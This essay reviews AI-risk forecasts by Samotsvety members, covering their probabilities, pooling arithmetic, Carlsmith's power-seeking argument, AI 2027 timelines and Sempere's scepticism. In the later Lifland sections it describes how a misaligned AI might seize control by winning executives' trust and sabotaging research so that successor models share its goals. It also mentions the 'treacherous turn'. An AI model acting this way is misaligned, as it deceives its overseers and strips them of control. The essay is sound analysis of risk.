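# Eli Lifland, Nuño Sempere and the spread of AI-risk forecasts within Samotsvety

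## What Samotsvety forecast in 2022 and 2023, and how far its members disagreed

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who have done unusually well in public forecasting tournaments. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland were its main founders. In September 2022 the group published its members' estimates of the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2100, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland has also publicly argued for a 35% chance of such a takeover by 2100, and Sempere for about a 10% chance of "doom" by 2070.

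Samotsvety's members ended up very far apart on AI risk even though they had a measured record of good judgement, had mostly read the same long report on the subject, and had discussed it together over several weeks.

### The group and its record

The three founders first forecast as a team on INFER, a public platform then called CSET-Foretell. Relative scores there are based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster stated and what happened, so lower is better. Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, a page of results and member profiles, lists the team's relative score for 2020 as −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 the scores were −3.259 and −0.889. On Good Judgment Open, another public platform, Yagudin has a Brier score of 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301.

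Over time the founders invited others who had strong records and made sensible comments. Most came from Good Judgment Open, and a few from two other forecasting platforms, INFER and Metaculus. Some members joined through social connections. Lifland acknowledges that this tilted the group somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Worry about AI catastrophe is common in that movement.

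People often call Samotsvety's members superforecasters, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in a remark that the group quotes on its homepage. The word also has a narrower meaning, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* traces to a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won and gave the title to the top 2% of its forecasters each year. In 2022 only a few Samotsvety members held the title. Profiles mostly from 2023 mark eight of sixteen members as superforecasters, none of them a founder.

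The tournament's questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and Samotsvety's own record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Forecasters can discover their mistakes on such questions much sooner than mistakes in forecasts about 2100. For example, one member gave 81% to the US Supreme Court overturning a lower court's ruling in *Moore v. Harper*, an election-law case. The Court upheld the ruling, and Samotsvety published a post-mortem that partly blamed the choice of base rate, the past frequency of similar outcomes.

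### What the members had read

Most of the members who forecast AI risk had first read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), though those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched the accompanying talk. The group discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings. It breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Joe Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

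His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, and the three letters stand for three properties. The systems have *advanced* capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They do agentic *planning*: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And they have *strategic* awareness, so that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power would bring about. The six steps, all by 2070, are these:

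1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
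6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, but Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, such as extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Carlsmith worried that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps could give too low an answer. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so set the later probabilities too low. They may also hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, in which case adding steps lowers the answer whatever the facts are. And a catastrophe could happen without some of the steps, which makes the product a lower bound. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%,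 and again got about 5%. This was a weak check because he had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues he would probably not have met if they hadn't been concerned about it.

Almost all the forecasters seemed to put at least a 5% chance on disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many put 10% or more. Lifland had expected them to be very sceptical of the report.

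### The September 2022 survey

Lifland mentioned that reaction in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on the long-term future. A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked whether Lifland could share the group's numbers on takeover and on timing. Separately, the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, asked the group for three forecasts about AGI (artificial general intelligence). Lifland sent out surveys covering all five questions. Eleven people answered, and Samotsvety published the results on 9 September 2022.

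| Question | All eleven | The five newcomers to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

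In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take power from humanity. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasters used the foundation's definition of AGI, which is based on economic effect: AI that brings about a transformation as profound as if cheap AI could fully replace human labour.

The 38% and the 25% are estimates of different things. The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, and it covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including ones without a takeover. Lifland said the broader scope made a real difference to his own answer, though takeover accounted for most of his estimate.

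In the middle column, Lifland tries to correct for the tilt towards effective altruism by pooling the five people who were not highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. Most of them had had little contact with the movement, and one shared its outlook without being involved. Their forecasts of danger are much lower than the whole group's, at 14% against 25% for takeover and 23% against 38% for catastrophe given AGI. The split only partly corrects for the tilt because it separates people by what they believed before joining. All five then became part of the group, and several members of this kind had since become more involved in effective altruism.

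The forecasters lacked the time to write up their reasons, so a reader who finds 91.5% or 3% absurd has no argument to examine. Lifland thanked ten forecasters, who with him make up the eleven, so readers know who took part but not who gave which number.

Lifland said he would rely on the pooled figures less than on individual forecasts by people with very good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith, but more than on a pooled forecast from superforecasters. He admitted to bias in the second comparison.

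### How the group pooled its forecasts

To get a single figure for each question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest forecast and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.

The eleven forecasts behind each figure in the survey have not been published. The group did publish eight individual forecasts from a later exercise, in January 2023, which illustrate the arithmetic. The eight members put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 75, 70, 58, 73, 65, 65, 50 and 44%. As odds, these are 3.00, 2.33, 1.38, 2.70, 1.86, 1.86, 1.00 and 0.79. Without the highest and lowest, the odds multiply to about 30.0. The sixth root of that is 1.76, which is a probability of 1.76 ÷ 2.76, or about 64%. Including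 all eight gives 63%, as does the ordinary average of the probabilities.

The method makes almost no difference here because the eight people nearly agree, but it matters much more for takeover. The lowest and highest takeover forecasts, 3% and 91.5%, have an ordinary average of 47%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 37%. Trimming removes both before pooling, so the published 25% is based on the nine forecasts in between. If Lifland applied the same rule to the five newcomers, as his description implies, their 14% is based on three forecasts.

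### The January 2023 update on timing

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for new forecasts to include in a review of predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. Members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss their forecasts. On average, eight forecasters gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). The year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving was, on average, 2041.

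These forecasts use a different definition of AGI, under which it arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% for general knowledge who can also consult experts. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine while the human participants try to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of those participants. The group recognized that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become economically important, so it told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

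The group described its 2022 figures, 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, as a bit lower than the new ones. That understates the nearer-term change, from about one chance in three by late 2042 to about one in two by 2041. This doubles the odds, though some of the shift may come from the new definition.

They gave several reasons. They had had more time to think, including about selection effects, since the arguments that reached them might already have been filtered. They had used the latest AI systems at length, watched other people build on them, and seen Microsoft in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Overall, they had also moved towards picturing progress year by year and asking what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan. Some still gave substantial weight to methods such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the run of failures so far and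 tends to produce late dates.

Epoch AI singled out this change of method as a large factor in the shorter timelines. When its staff divided their confidence among five forecasts based on human judgement, they gave Samotsvety's the highest weight, 0.40, and the next highest got 0.23. These weights reflect confidence in the group's forecast of timing, and don't support its figures for takeover or catastrophe.

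Samotsvety has not updated those figures on its blog. When the group rebuilt its feed in May 2026, the newest post was still one from October 2024. In that post, seven members estimated the chances of various disasters killing more than a million people in a single year during the following decade, rather than the chance of AI takeover by 2100.

### Danger and dates

Percentages are a poor guide to how much two forecasters disagree when one forecast is near 0% or 100%. The member at 91.5% gave takeover about 30 times the probability that the member at 3% did, and the member at 3% gave avoiding takeover about 11 times the probability that the other did. Dividing the first member's odds of takeover by the second's combines both ratios and gives a factor of about 350.

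| Question | Lowest and highest forecast | Highest odds ÷ lowest odds |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 (2022) | 4%, 98% | about 1,180 |
| Misaligned takeover by 2100 (2022) | 3%, 91.5% | about 350 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 (2022) | 45%, 99.5% | about 240 |
| AGI within 20 years (2022) | 10%, 70% | 21 |
| AGI by 2100 (2022) | 45%, 80% | about 5 |
| AGI by 2050 (2023) | 44%, 75% | about 4 |

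On the whole, members disagreed far more about danger than about dates. The exception is transformative AI, a question about dates with a spread nearly as wide as the one for takeover. The spread is that wide because of a single forecast of 99.5%. If that forecast had been 95%, the factor would have been 23. No member gave more than 80% for AGI by 2100, a closely related question, although that question made no allowance for a catastrophe happening first.

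The same complaint applies to the figures for danger, which also compare just two people. Lifland noted that a few of the questions had one or two outliers at each end, with the other forecasts fairly close together. The 2023 spreads come from fewer people, who had just met to talk. I would not rely on the exact ratios if the pooled figures, which leave out the extremes, did not point the same way.

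The five newcomers to effective altruism gave slightly higher chances than the whole group for transformative AI and for AGI by 2100, and a slightly lower chance for AGI within 20 years. But their odds of AI takeover, and of catastrophe given AGI, were about half the group's.

A forecast about Taiwan gives some idea of how much members disagree on the group's more usual questions. (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it's about the future* reproduces part of a profile by Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who sat in on a meeting where members estimated the chance that China will control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. The answers he quotes run from 8% to 24%, a factor of just under 4 in odds. This is only one question on one day, but the spread is about the same as the members' spread on AGI by 2050 and much smaller than their spread on takeover.

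When a reader asked about the wide ranges in the 2022 survey, Lifland replied that such ranges were common on questions this hard. He thought large differences often come from deep disagreements in intuition that are very difficult to resolve. A narrow range would have worried him more, he said, because it might have meant that members were herding, or anchoring on one another's numbers.

Yagudin replied that even one person's estimate varies a lot on a topic this complex. He quoted a footnote in which Carlsmith admits that his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. That is a factor of 11 in odds, from one person who had written a long report on the question. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for all his steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, a factor of 66 in odds. Some of the spread among Samotsvety's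 members may therefore be variation that each of them would have shown if asked again a month later. Nobody can tell how much, because the survey recorded one number per person and no reasons.

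## Eli Lifland's higher estimate and how his views have developed

Lifland published his own estimate eight days before the group's survey came out. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), he gave a 35% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. He also gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by then, barring an earlier catastrophe. He disagreed with MacAskill, who had put the chance of takeover this century at around 3% in an endnote to the book.

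Measured in odds, Lifland's 35% is 1.6 times the group's pooled forecast of 25%, and the group's highest forecast, 91.5%, is 20 times his. He said the forecasts requested in the survey were "relatively similar" to those in his review, so his survey answer may have differed a little from the one in his review. He could also see himself ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% on takeover after more thought and discussion, which covers most of the group's range.

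Lifland based the 80% partly on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. One of her calculations assumes that developing transformative AI would take as many computations as all the animals in history performed. Even that demanding assumption gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which Lifland treated as a soft lower bound. He added that AI was already speeding up AI research a little, and that many of the people who had thought hardest about the question gave at least 67%. He put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at only 10–15%.

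### His probability for each step

Lifland got the 35% by multiplying his own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps, with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070. He first published 40%, then found he had multiplied the six numbers wrongly. He also reviewed Carlsmith's report, giving a second set of probabilities for 2070. Carlsmith added the review on 14 October 2022 to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), his list of the reviews that Open Philanthropy had solicited.

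| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Much harder to build ones that don't seek power | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 80% |
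| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 35% |

Lifland and Carlsmith agree on the first and last steps of their forecasts for 2070. The sixfold difference in their final estimates comes from the four steps in between, mostly from the two about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether damage on a huge scale would become a permanent loss of control.

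On the first of these, Lifland thought that controlling an agent much more capable than oneself would be very hard. He liked the analogy of a child having to hire an adult to run the child's company. He saw little hope in existing methods of alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. His biggest hope was that AI systems too limited to be dangerous could help automate alignment research, though he was unsure how much this would help.

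He also thought that if alignment is so hard that one company deploys a power-seeking system, other companies will probably do the same, and the systems will keep getting smarter and more numerous.

Lifland gave 80% for disempowerment because he thought there were few levels of capability at which an AI system could cause a trillion dollars of damage but could not take over. The argument is weaker if capabilities improve slowly, because systems could then spend years in that range while people respond. Lifland allowed for this to some extent. He had some hope that a huge "warning shot" would wake people up, or that killing everyone would turn out to be extremely difficult.

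Lifland found two of the other reviews of Carlsmith's report the most compelling. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of AI doom by 2070 at more than 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became Lifland's co-author, put it at 65%. Soares argued that developers under pressure would persuade themselves that a system was safe, so it might not even need to look very good, and he pointed to the world's handling of COVID. Kokotajlo thought Carlsmith was too cautious about the incentives to build APS systems. He wrote that it had been fairly hard to tell whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers, but by 1960 it was obvious that computers would have at least a few important military uses.

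Lifland was less persuaded by a more sceptical review from Ben Garfinkel, which MacAskill had liked. He also raised his estimate somewhat after finding Samotsvety's members less sceptical than he had expected. His figure and the group's are not independent, since he drew on its members' views and was one of the eleven people surveyed.

Lifland described the 35% as his independent impression, meaning his view before adjusting for what other people think. He then noted that many people he respected had lower estimates and some had substantially higher ones, and he stayed at 35%.

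### Whether the six steps lead people to low numbers

In his review of the report, Lifland argued that its structure biases readers towards low estimates. Readers working through its six steps tend to ask how likely it is that a particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity. Lifland thought it more useful to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody ever deploys such a system. He compared this state to a "win condition" in a board game, a position from which a player can be fairly confident of winning.

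The two questions can prompt very different answers when many developers are involved. Suppose that 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real developers' chances would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But a reader who pictures a single developer will miss how the risk accumulates across developers.

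Carlsmith replied that asking how the world reaches a near-ideal future was too broad for his report. That question would bring in people misusing AI systems that work as intended, mediocre futures without any obvious catastrophe, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems was important, and that the report could perhaps have stressed it more. Lifland accepted that other risks were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

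I think the objection is a good reason to distrust low estimates from the six steps, but it doesn't supply a number to replace them. Lifland's own 30% comes from the same six steps.

### Why 35% and 50% are compatible

Six days after Samotsvety published its survey, Lifland put his overall chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. He did so in *Forecasting thread* (2022), where he invited others to say how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. He labelled his answer exploratory and broke it down by date:

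| AGI arrives | Chance of arriving then | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The contributions add up to about 50%. This estimate is higher than 35% because it isn't limited to takeovers and has no end date. The chances in the second column add up to 100%, so Lifland was assuming that AGI would arrive eventually.

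A rough calculation shows how much each difference matters. His 80% for transformative AI by 2100 leaves 20% for a later arrival, which contributes 9 percentage points at the 45% risk he gave for late dates. Without those points, the total is about 41%, and the remaining gap of 6 points would come from catastrophes other than takeover. This fits his review of the Carlsmith report, where he gave 30% for the six steps and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. The calculation treats AGI and transformative AI as the same thing, but Lifland didn't define AGI in the thread.

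He also divided up the 50% of cases in which things go well:

- In 10%, alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense precautions are enough.
- In 20%, researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems.
- In the other 20%, they need the same hard work, and governments and companies also coordinate to slow down, which leaves plenty of time to study systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous.

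Lifland thought later AGI would help most if success depends mainly on technical work, because the field would have longer to grow. Even then he was unsure, since researchers might not get more time with the powerful systems they most need to study. A delay might also produce more warning shots and so encourage coordination, but the leading developers by then might be less concerned about safety. The date therefore made only a moderate difference to his estimates, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at almost half even if AGI arrived after 2060.

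### *AI 2027* and the forecasts since

Lifland later joined the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of advanced AI. In April 2025 he and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might overtake humans. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had previously worked at OpenAI. When it came out, Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

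In the story, AI systems take over programming in 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that they far surpass humans by the end of the year. Staff at the leading company notice signs that their AI is misaligned, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, AI systems gain control of nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans. In the other it slows down for a few months and aligns its AI. The authors thought the first ending was more likely.

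They also built a model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This AI would be as useful to a company as 30 copies of each of its human programmers, all working 30 times as fast. The model's median date was December 2028, meaning a 50% chance of arrival by then. Lifland chose 2030 as his own median to allow for errors in the model that he could not yet identify.

Lifland and his colleagues later found that the model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up AI research. It assumed that doubling researchers' speed would double the rate of progress, although improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Lifland explained the error in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview released in August 2026. That month he judged that 2030 looked closer to the truth than the model's date.

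The group's later forecasts use different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "top-expert-dominating AI", which the group also calls AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human.

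| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | about 2031 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | 2035 | 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2030 | mid 2028 |

Lifland has expected each milestone later than Kokotajlo has. At the start of 2026 his median for superintelligence was 2036. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April both men moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, judged by how long they take a person. Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4.5.

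His forecasts range widely around his medians. In the interview, which he evidently recorded before the April update, he gave about a 20% chance that an automated coder would arrive by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance that it would arrive no earlier than the late 2030s.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published another update on the AI Futures Project's blog on 16 August 2026. Their dates had moved slightly earlier. They said the forecasts now assumed that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible, so the August dates make no allowance for governments slowing AI down. They had not been clear about this assumption before, though some of them had already been making it.

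The August update also introduced a forecast based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was already 2, that it would reach 20 with an automated coder, and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Lifland had looked at the results of this simple model before choosing his own inputs for uplift, so any agreement between it and his other forecasts is weaker evidence.

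He again set his dates later than the model's, partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. His adjustment was smaller than before because his team had tested the new model much more thoroughly. He expected progress after the automated coder to be faster than the model predicted, mainly because AI would also automate the design and production of computer hardware.

### His views on takeover in 2026

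Lifland doesn't appear to have published an overall probability of AI takeover since 2022, so the 35% may not be his current view. In the interview he said he was "just generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". The team had no model of alignment comparable to its models for forecasting dates. *AI 2027* depicts misaligned AI largely because most of its authors already expected misalignment, so it is not separate evidence that misalignment is likely.

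He was more definite about how a takeover might happen. He thought a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside its company than to escape, because the leading companies control most of the computing power. It could gain the trust of executives and officials, take over more and more of their decisions, and sabotage the company's research so that the next AI shared its goals. Lifland thought competition between several companies might change this, but he wasn't sure which way.

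AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, also asked whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Lifland put the chance below 50%. He said such an AI would have to give up very little to keep humans alive, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. This is compatible with the 95% he gave in 2022 to the last of Carlsmith's steps, because people could survive a takeover and still permanently lose control of the future.

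His AGI timelines have changed much more clearly. The probabilities in his 2022 thread imply a median arrival date of about 2050, and by April 2026 his median was in the first half of the 2030s. Earlier dates alone would not raise his old takeover estimate much. If he had been certain in 2022 that APS systems would arrive by 2100, and had kept his other five probabilities, the estimate would have been 44% instead of 35%.

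## Nuño Sempere's lower estimate and how far it lies from Lifland's

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, dated 23 January 2023, Sempere argued against high estimates such as an 80% chance of "doom" by 2070. He thought the risk was important but felt that something had gone wrong when people treated catastrophe as almost certain. He gave about a 40% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom.

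Sempere didn't show how he reached either number. The essay lists reasons for unease. He warned that putting a gut feeling into words can turn into rationalising it, and acknowledged that he mixed controversial points with obvious ones. He was also largely arguing with a view that he had picked up, and only partly digested, between 2016 and 2019 from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the web forum LessWrong and a series of rationality workshops. He acknowledged that perhaps nobody still held it. He linked to the essay on The Motte, a discussion forum, in a post titled *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, and invited readers to tell him that he was "the crazy one".

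The longest reply came from a MIRI staff member who worked on research communications and thought the case for extremely high risk was very strong.

### Old concepts and new systems

MIRI began its work in the 2000s, before deep learning (training large neural networks on data) came to dominate AI. Sempere thought many of the early arguments came from imagining quite different machines. One was AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and picks the best action. Another was a far stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb. He wrote that imagining such machines is a good way to find things that could go wrong, but doesn't show that they will. He listed several worries that might not apply by default to near-term systems, including alien values, a drive for world domination, and the "treacherous turn", in which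 an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people.

He also worried more generally that long chains of reasoning built from rough concepts can look sound and still fail. His example was Georgism, the proposal to raise all government revenue by taxing the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so the tax seems not to distort anyone's decisions. But someone has to measure the land's value, and that may introduce inefficiency. Sempere thought this problem was severe in forecasts that look ten or thirty years ahead.

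The MIRI commenter thought that deep learning had made things worse because it is an opaque and indirect way to build an intelligent system and gives developers few ways to control how the system reasons. Sempere asked what the commenter was comparing it with. An AI that does the kinds of things its training rewarded seemed safer to him than one that pursues a goal its programmers wrote down, since nobody knows how to write down the right goal. He added that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed much safer than a self-improving AI with the same abilities would have been. The commenter answered that GPT-3 was the wrong example because it was not an AGI, and that the fair comparison was between an AGI built by deep learning and one built some other way.

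Both of them have a point. Opacity is a good reason to worry about deep learning, but it is a new argument and doesn't support the old ones that Sempere had stopped trusting. But losing faith in an argument that AI is dangerous is no new reason to believe it is safe. A person who does so goes back to what they would have believed without the argument, and Sempere didn't say what he would have believed.

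### Many steps or many routes

Breaking the danger into steps, as Carlsmith did, tends to produce low estimates. Nate Soares had argued that this is a fault of the method. Sempere thought the estimates might also be low because doom requires several separate things to happen. For example, an AI might cause a great catastrophe that doesn't end in human extinction. He thought the principled response was to give some probability to each explanation, and he leaned towards the second. He also felt that people around him expected him simply to accept Soares's argument.

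The MIRI commenter thought Soares's arguments were good, but that it was too strong to say they had "debunked" the idea that doom takes many steps. The commenter believed Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had discredited the broader assumption that reasoning in steps is generally reliable, and that people should look at the problem itself before deciding whether doom requires many things to happen or can happen in many ways.

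The forum commenter violet hour examined one version of the argument that there are many routes to doom. In this version, humanity will be dead by 2070 if any one of three things is true: there are fewer than 20 years to prepare for AGI, the technical problem of alignment isn't "pretty easy", or researchers don't take alignment seriously in a competent way. For these to be three routes, each must be deadly even when the other two go well. violet hour argued that nobody had shown this for any of them, and that showing it for all three would take many assumptions at once.

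Suppose that three failures each have an independent 50% chance of happening. If each would certainly cause human extinction, the chance of extinction is 87.5%. If each would have only a one-in-five chance of causing it, the total is about 27%. We can therefore infer little about the risk of extinction from a long list of possible failures until someone estimates how likely each is to be fatal by itself.

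Sempere's advice to give weight to both explanations is sensible, but it makes a low estimate harder to defend. Carlsmith's steps gave 5%, and Soares put the risk above 77%. Someone who takes a weighted average of those two figures and gets 10% is giving Soares's estimate a weight of no more than 7%.

### From unlimited intelligence to the next few decades

Sempere accepted a simple argument that AI will eventually be dangerous. A process with unlimited intelligence would be a great danger to humanity, so the danger must begin at some level of intelligence. If AI keeps improving, it will reach that level. He doubted that much could be inferred from this about the near future, because the same dangers may first appear in limited and less harmful forms. Even an accurate forecast of when AI will surpass humans would not establish when those dangers would arrive.

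He also thought that AGI, under some definitions, might arrive and not be very impressive. People adapted to electricity, the internet and social media, and they could also cope with AI even if it changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The MIRI commenter rejected the comparison because science and reasoning are not like steam engines. The commenter argued that an AGI that could do science would probably leave human scientists far behind immediately or very soon after it was created. In about a year, Go AI went from being too weak to beat the worst professionals to being unbeatable by the best. The commenter also thought that dire forecasts follow easily from the difficulty of getting extremely novel software right on the first try. Another commenter objected that this argument assumes a sudden jump in ability just before AGI, which is controversial among people who work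 on AI safety.

The MIRI commenter found little reassurance even in the prospect of a few years with AI at roughly the human level, because they saw no specific way to use that time to prevent a disaster later. Someone else suggested that governments could use it to agree not to build superintelligence at all.

Lifland's 80% for permanent disempowerment also depends on the time available, since he saw little gap between an AI that can do huge damage and one that can take over. If Sempere is right that dangers show up early in milder forms, people have more time to react, though that would lower the risk only if they used it well. One reader of Sempere's essay quoted the AI researcher Katja Grace, who suspects that people thinking about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. In her view, even a temporary delay or a modest cost to developers can matter.

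### Which arguments people hear

Sempere put most weight on his distrust of concepts, communities and the way arguments get selected. He wrote that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

He illustrated this with excerpts from a casual discussion among Samotsvety's members. One excerpt compares AI risk to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on rebutting it, so even a fair-minded newcomer will find that the defenders have better answers. Similarly, people who think AI risk is nonsense will usually work on something else. Their objections will sound weak beside the arguments of people who have spent years on the subject, though those objections might have been strong after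 the same amount of work.

Winning the argument is weak evidence when one side has done most of the arguing. The same discussion acknowledges that this doesn't show the apologists are wrong. Defenders of evolution also have ready answers to creationists. It would be better evidence if people tended to move towards one side as they learned more, provided they hadn't chosen to learn more because they already agreed.

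Sempere thought that one-to-one debate makes the problem worse. Some of the people most worried about AI had told him that each newcomer has a different reason for doubt, and that they can persuade each person by answering that reason. But if a hundred people have one objection each, their objections together may make a strong case, even if each person loses the debate. He wanted people to gather all the evidence on both sides and then weigh it.

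The MIRI commenter gave several reasons to think the effect was small:

- People have argued about AI risk for decades. Even if ten times as much effort goes into one side, this matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.
- Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on catastrophic risk, and they have money and status to lose if the public comes to see their field as dangerous.
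- MIRI itself began with the aim of building AGI as fast as possible, and only later came to fear it.

The commenter had also published a list of reasons to worry less about AI. Sempere replied that MIRI employed someone to work on research communications, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. The commenter took this as an accusation that MIRI was one-sided or holding back arguments. Sempere said he was not accusing anyone of bad faith. He argued that medieval scholars produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and that the fault may lie with the group even when every member is honest. Strong evidence, such as an experiment or a mathematical proof, would still change his mind, but he would give much less weight to fuzzy arguments.

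Sempere has the stronger argument on whether honest people can produce a lopsided debate, but less support for his view that the effect is large. Machine-learning researchers may be numerous and motivated enough to argue back, but that doesn't mean many of them have spent years doing so. His essay is also selective, since he mentions counterpoints from other Samotsvety members without saying what they were.

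He thought social pressure tilted the debate further. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI-risk organisations are based, often become more worried about AI. Sempere suspected that this was partly because people there treat high estimates as the rational ones. He had also spent time at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He said the camp took people out of their normal lives for long periods, which made them more open to unusual ideas, whether true or false. He called this a personal reason to lower his estimate and didn't expect it to persuade others. He later added a correction after an instructor told him that ESPR had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to fix these problems. The MIRI commenter had been to two CFAR workshops and found neither dishonest. The commenter also thought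 that wider society puts more pressure on people to dismiss AI risk than this community puts on them to accept it.

People should discount arguments that have been filtered before reaching them, but some readers had already done so. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, said they found the arguments for high risk fairly persuasive but had lowered their estimate to near 5% because of worries like Sempere's. They saw little reason in the essay to go lower. Another commenter asked why so many people stopped at 5% and not at one in a thousand, and suspected that 5% had come to mean "can't rule it out". The same question applies to Sempere's 10%, because his arguments are reasons to go below 80% but don't determine how far.

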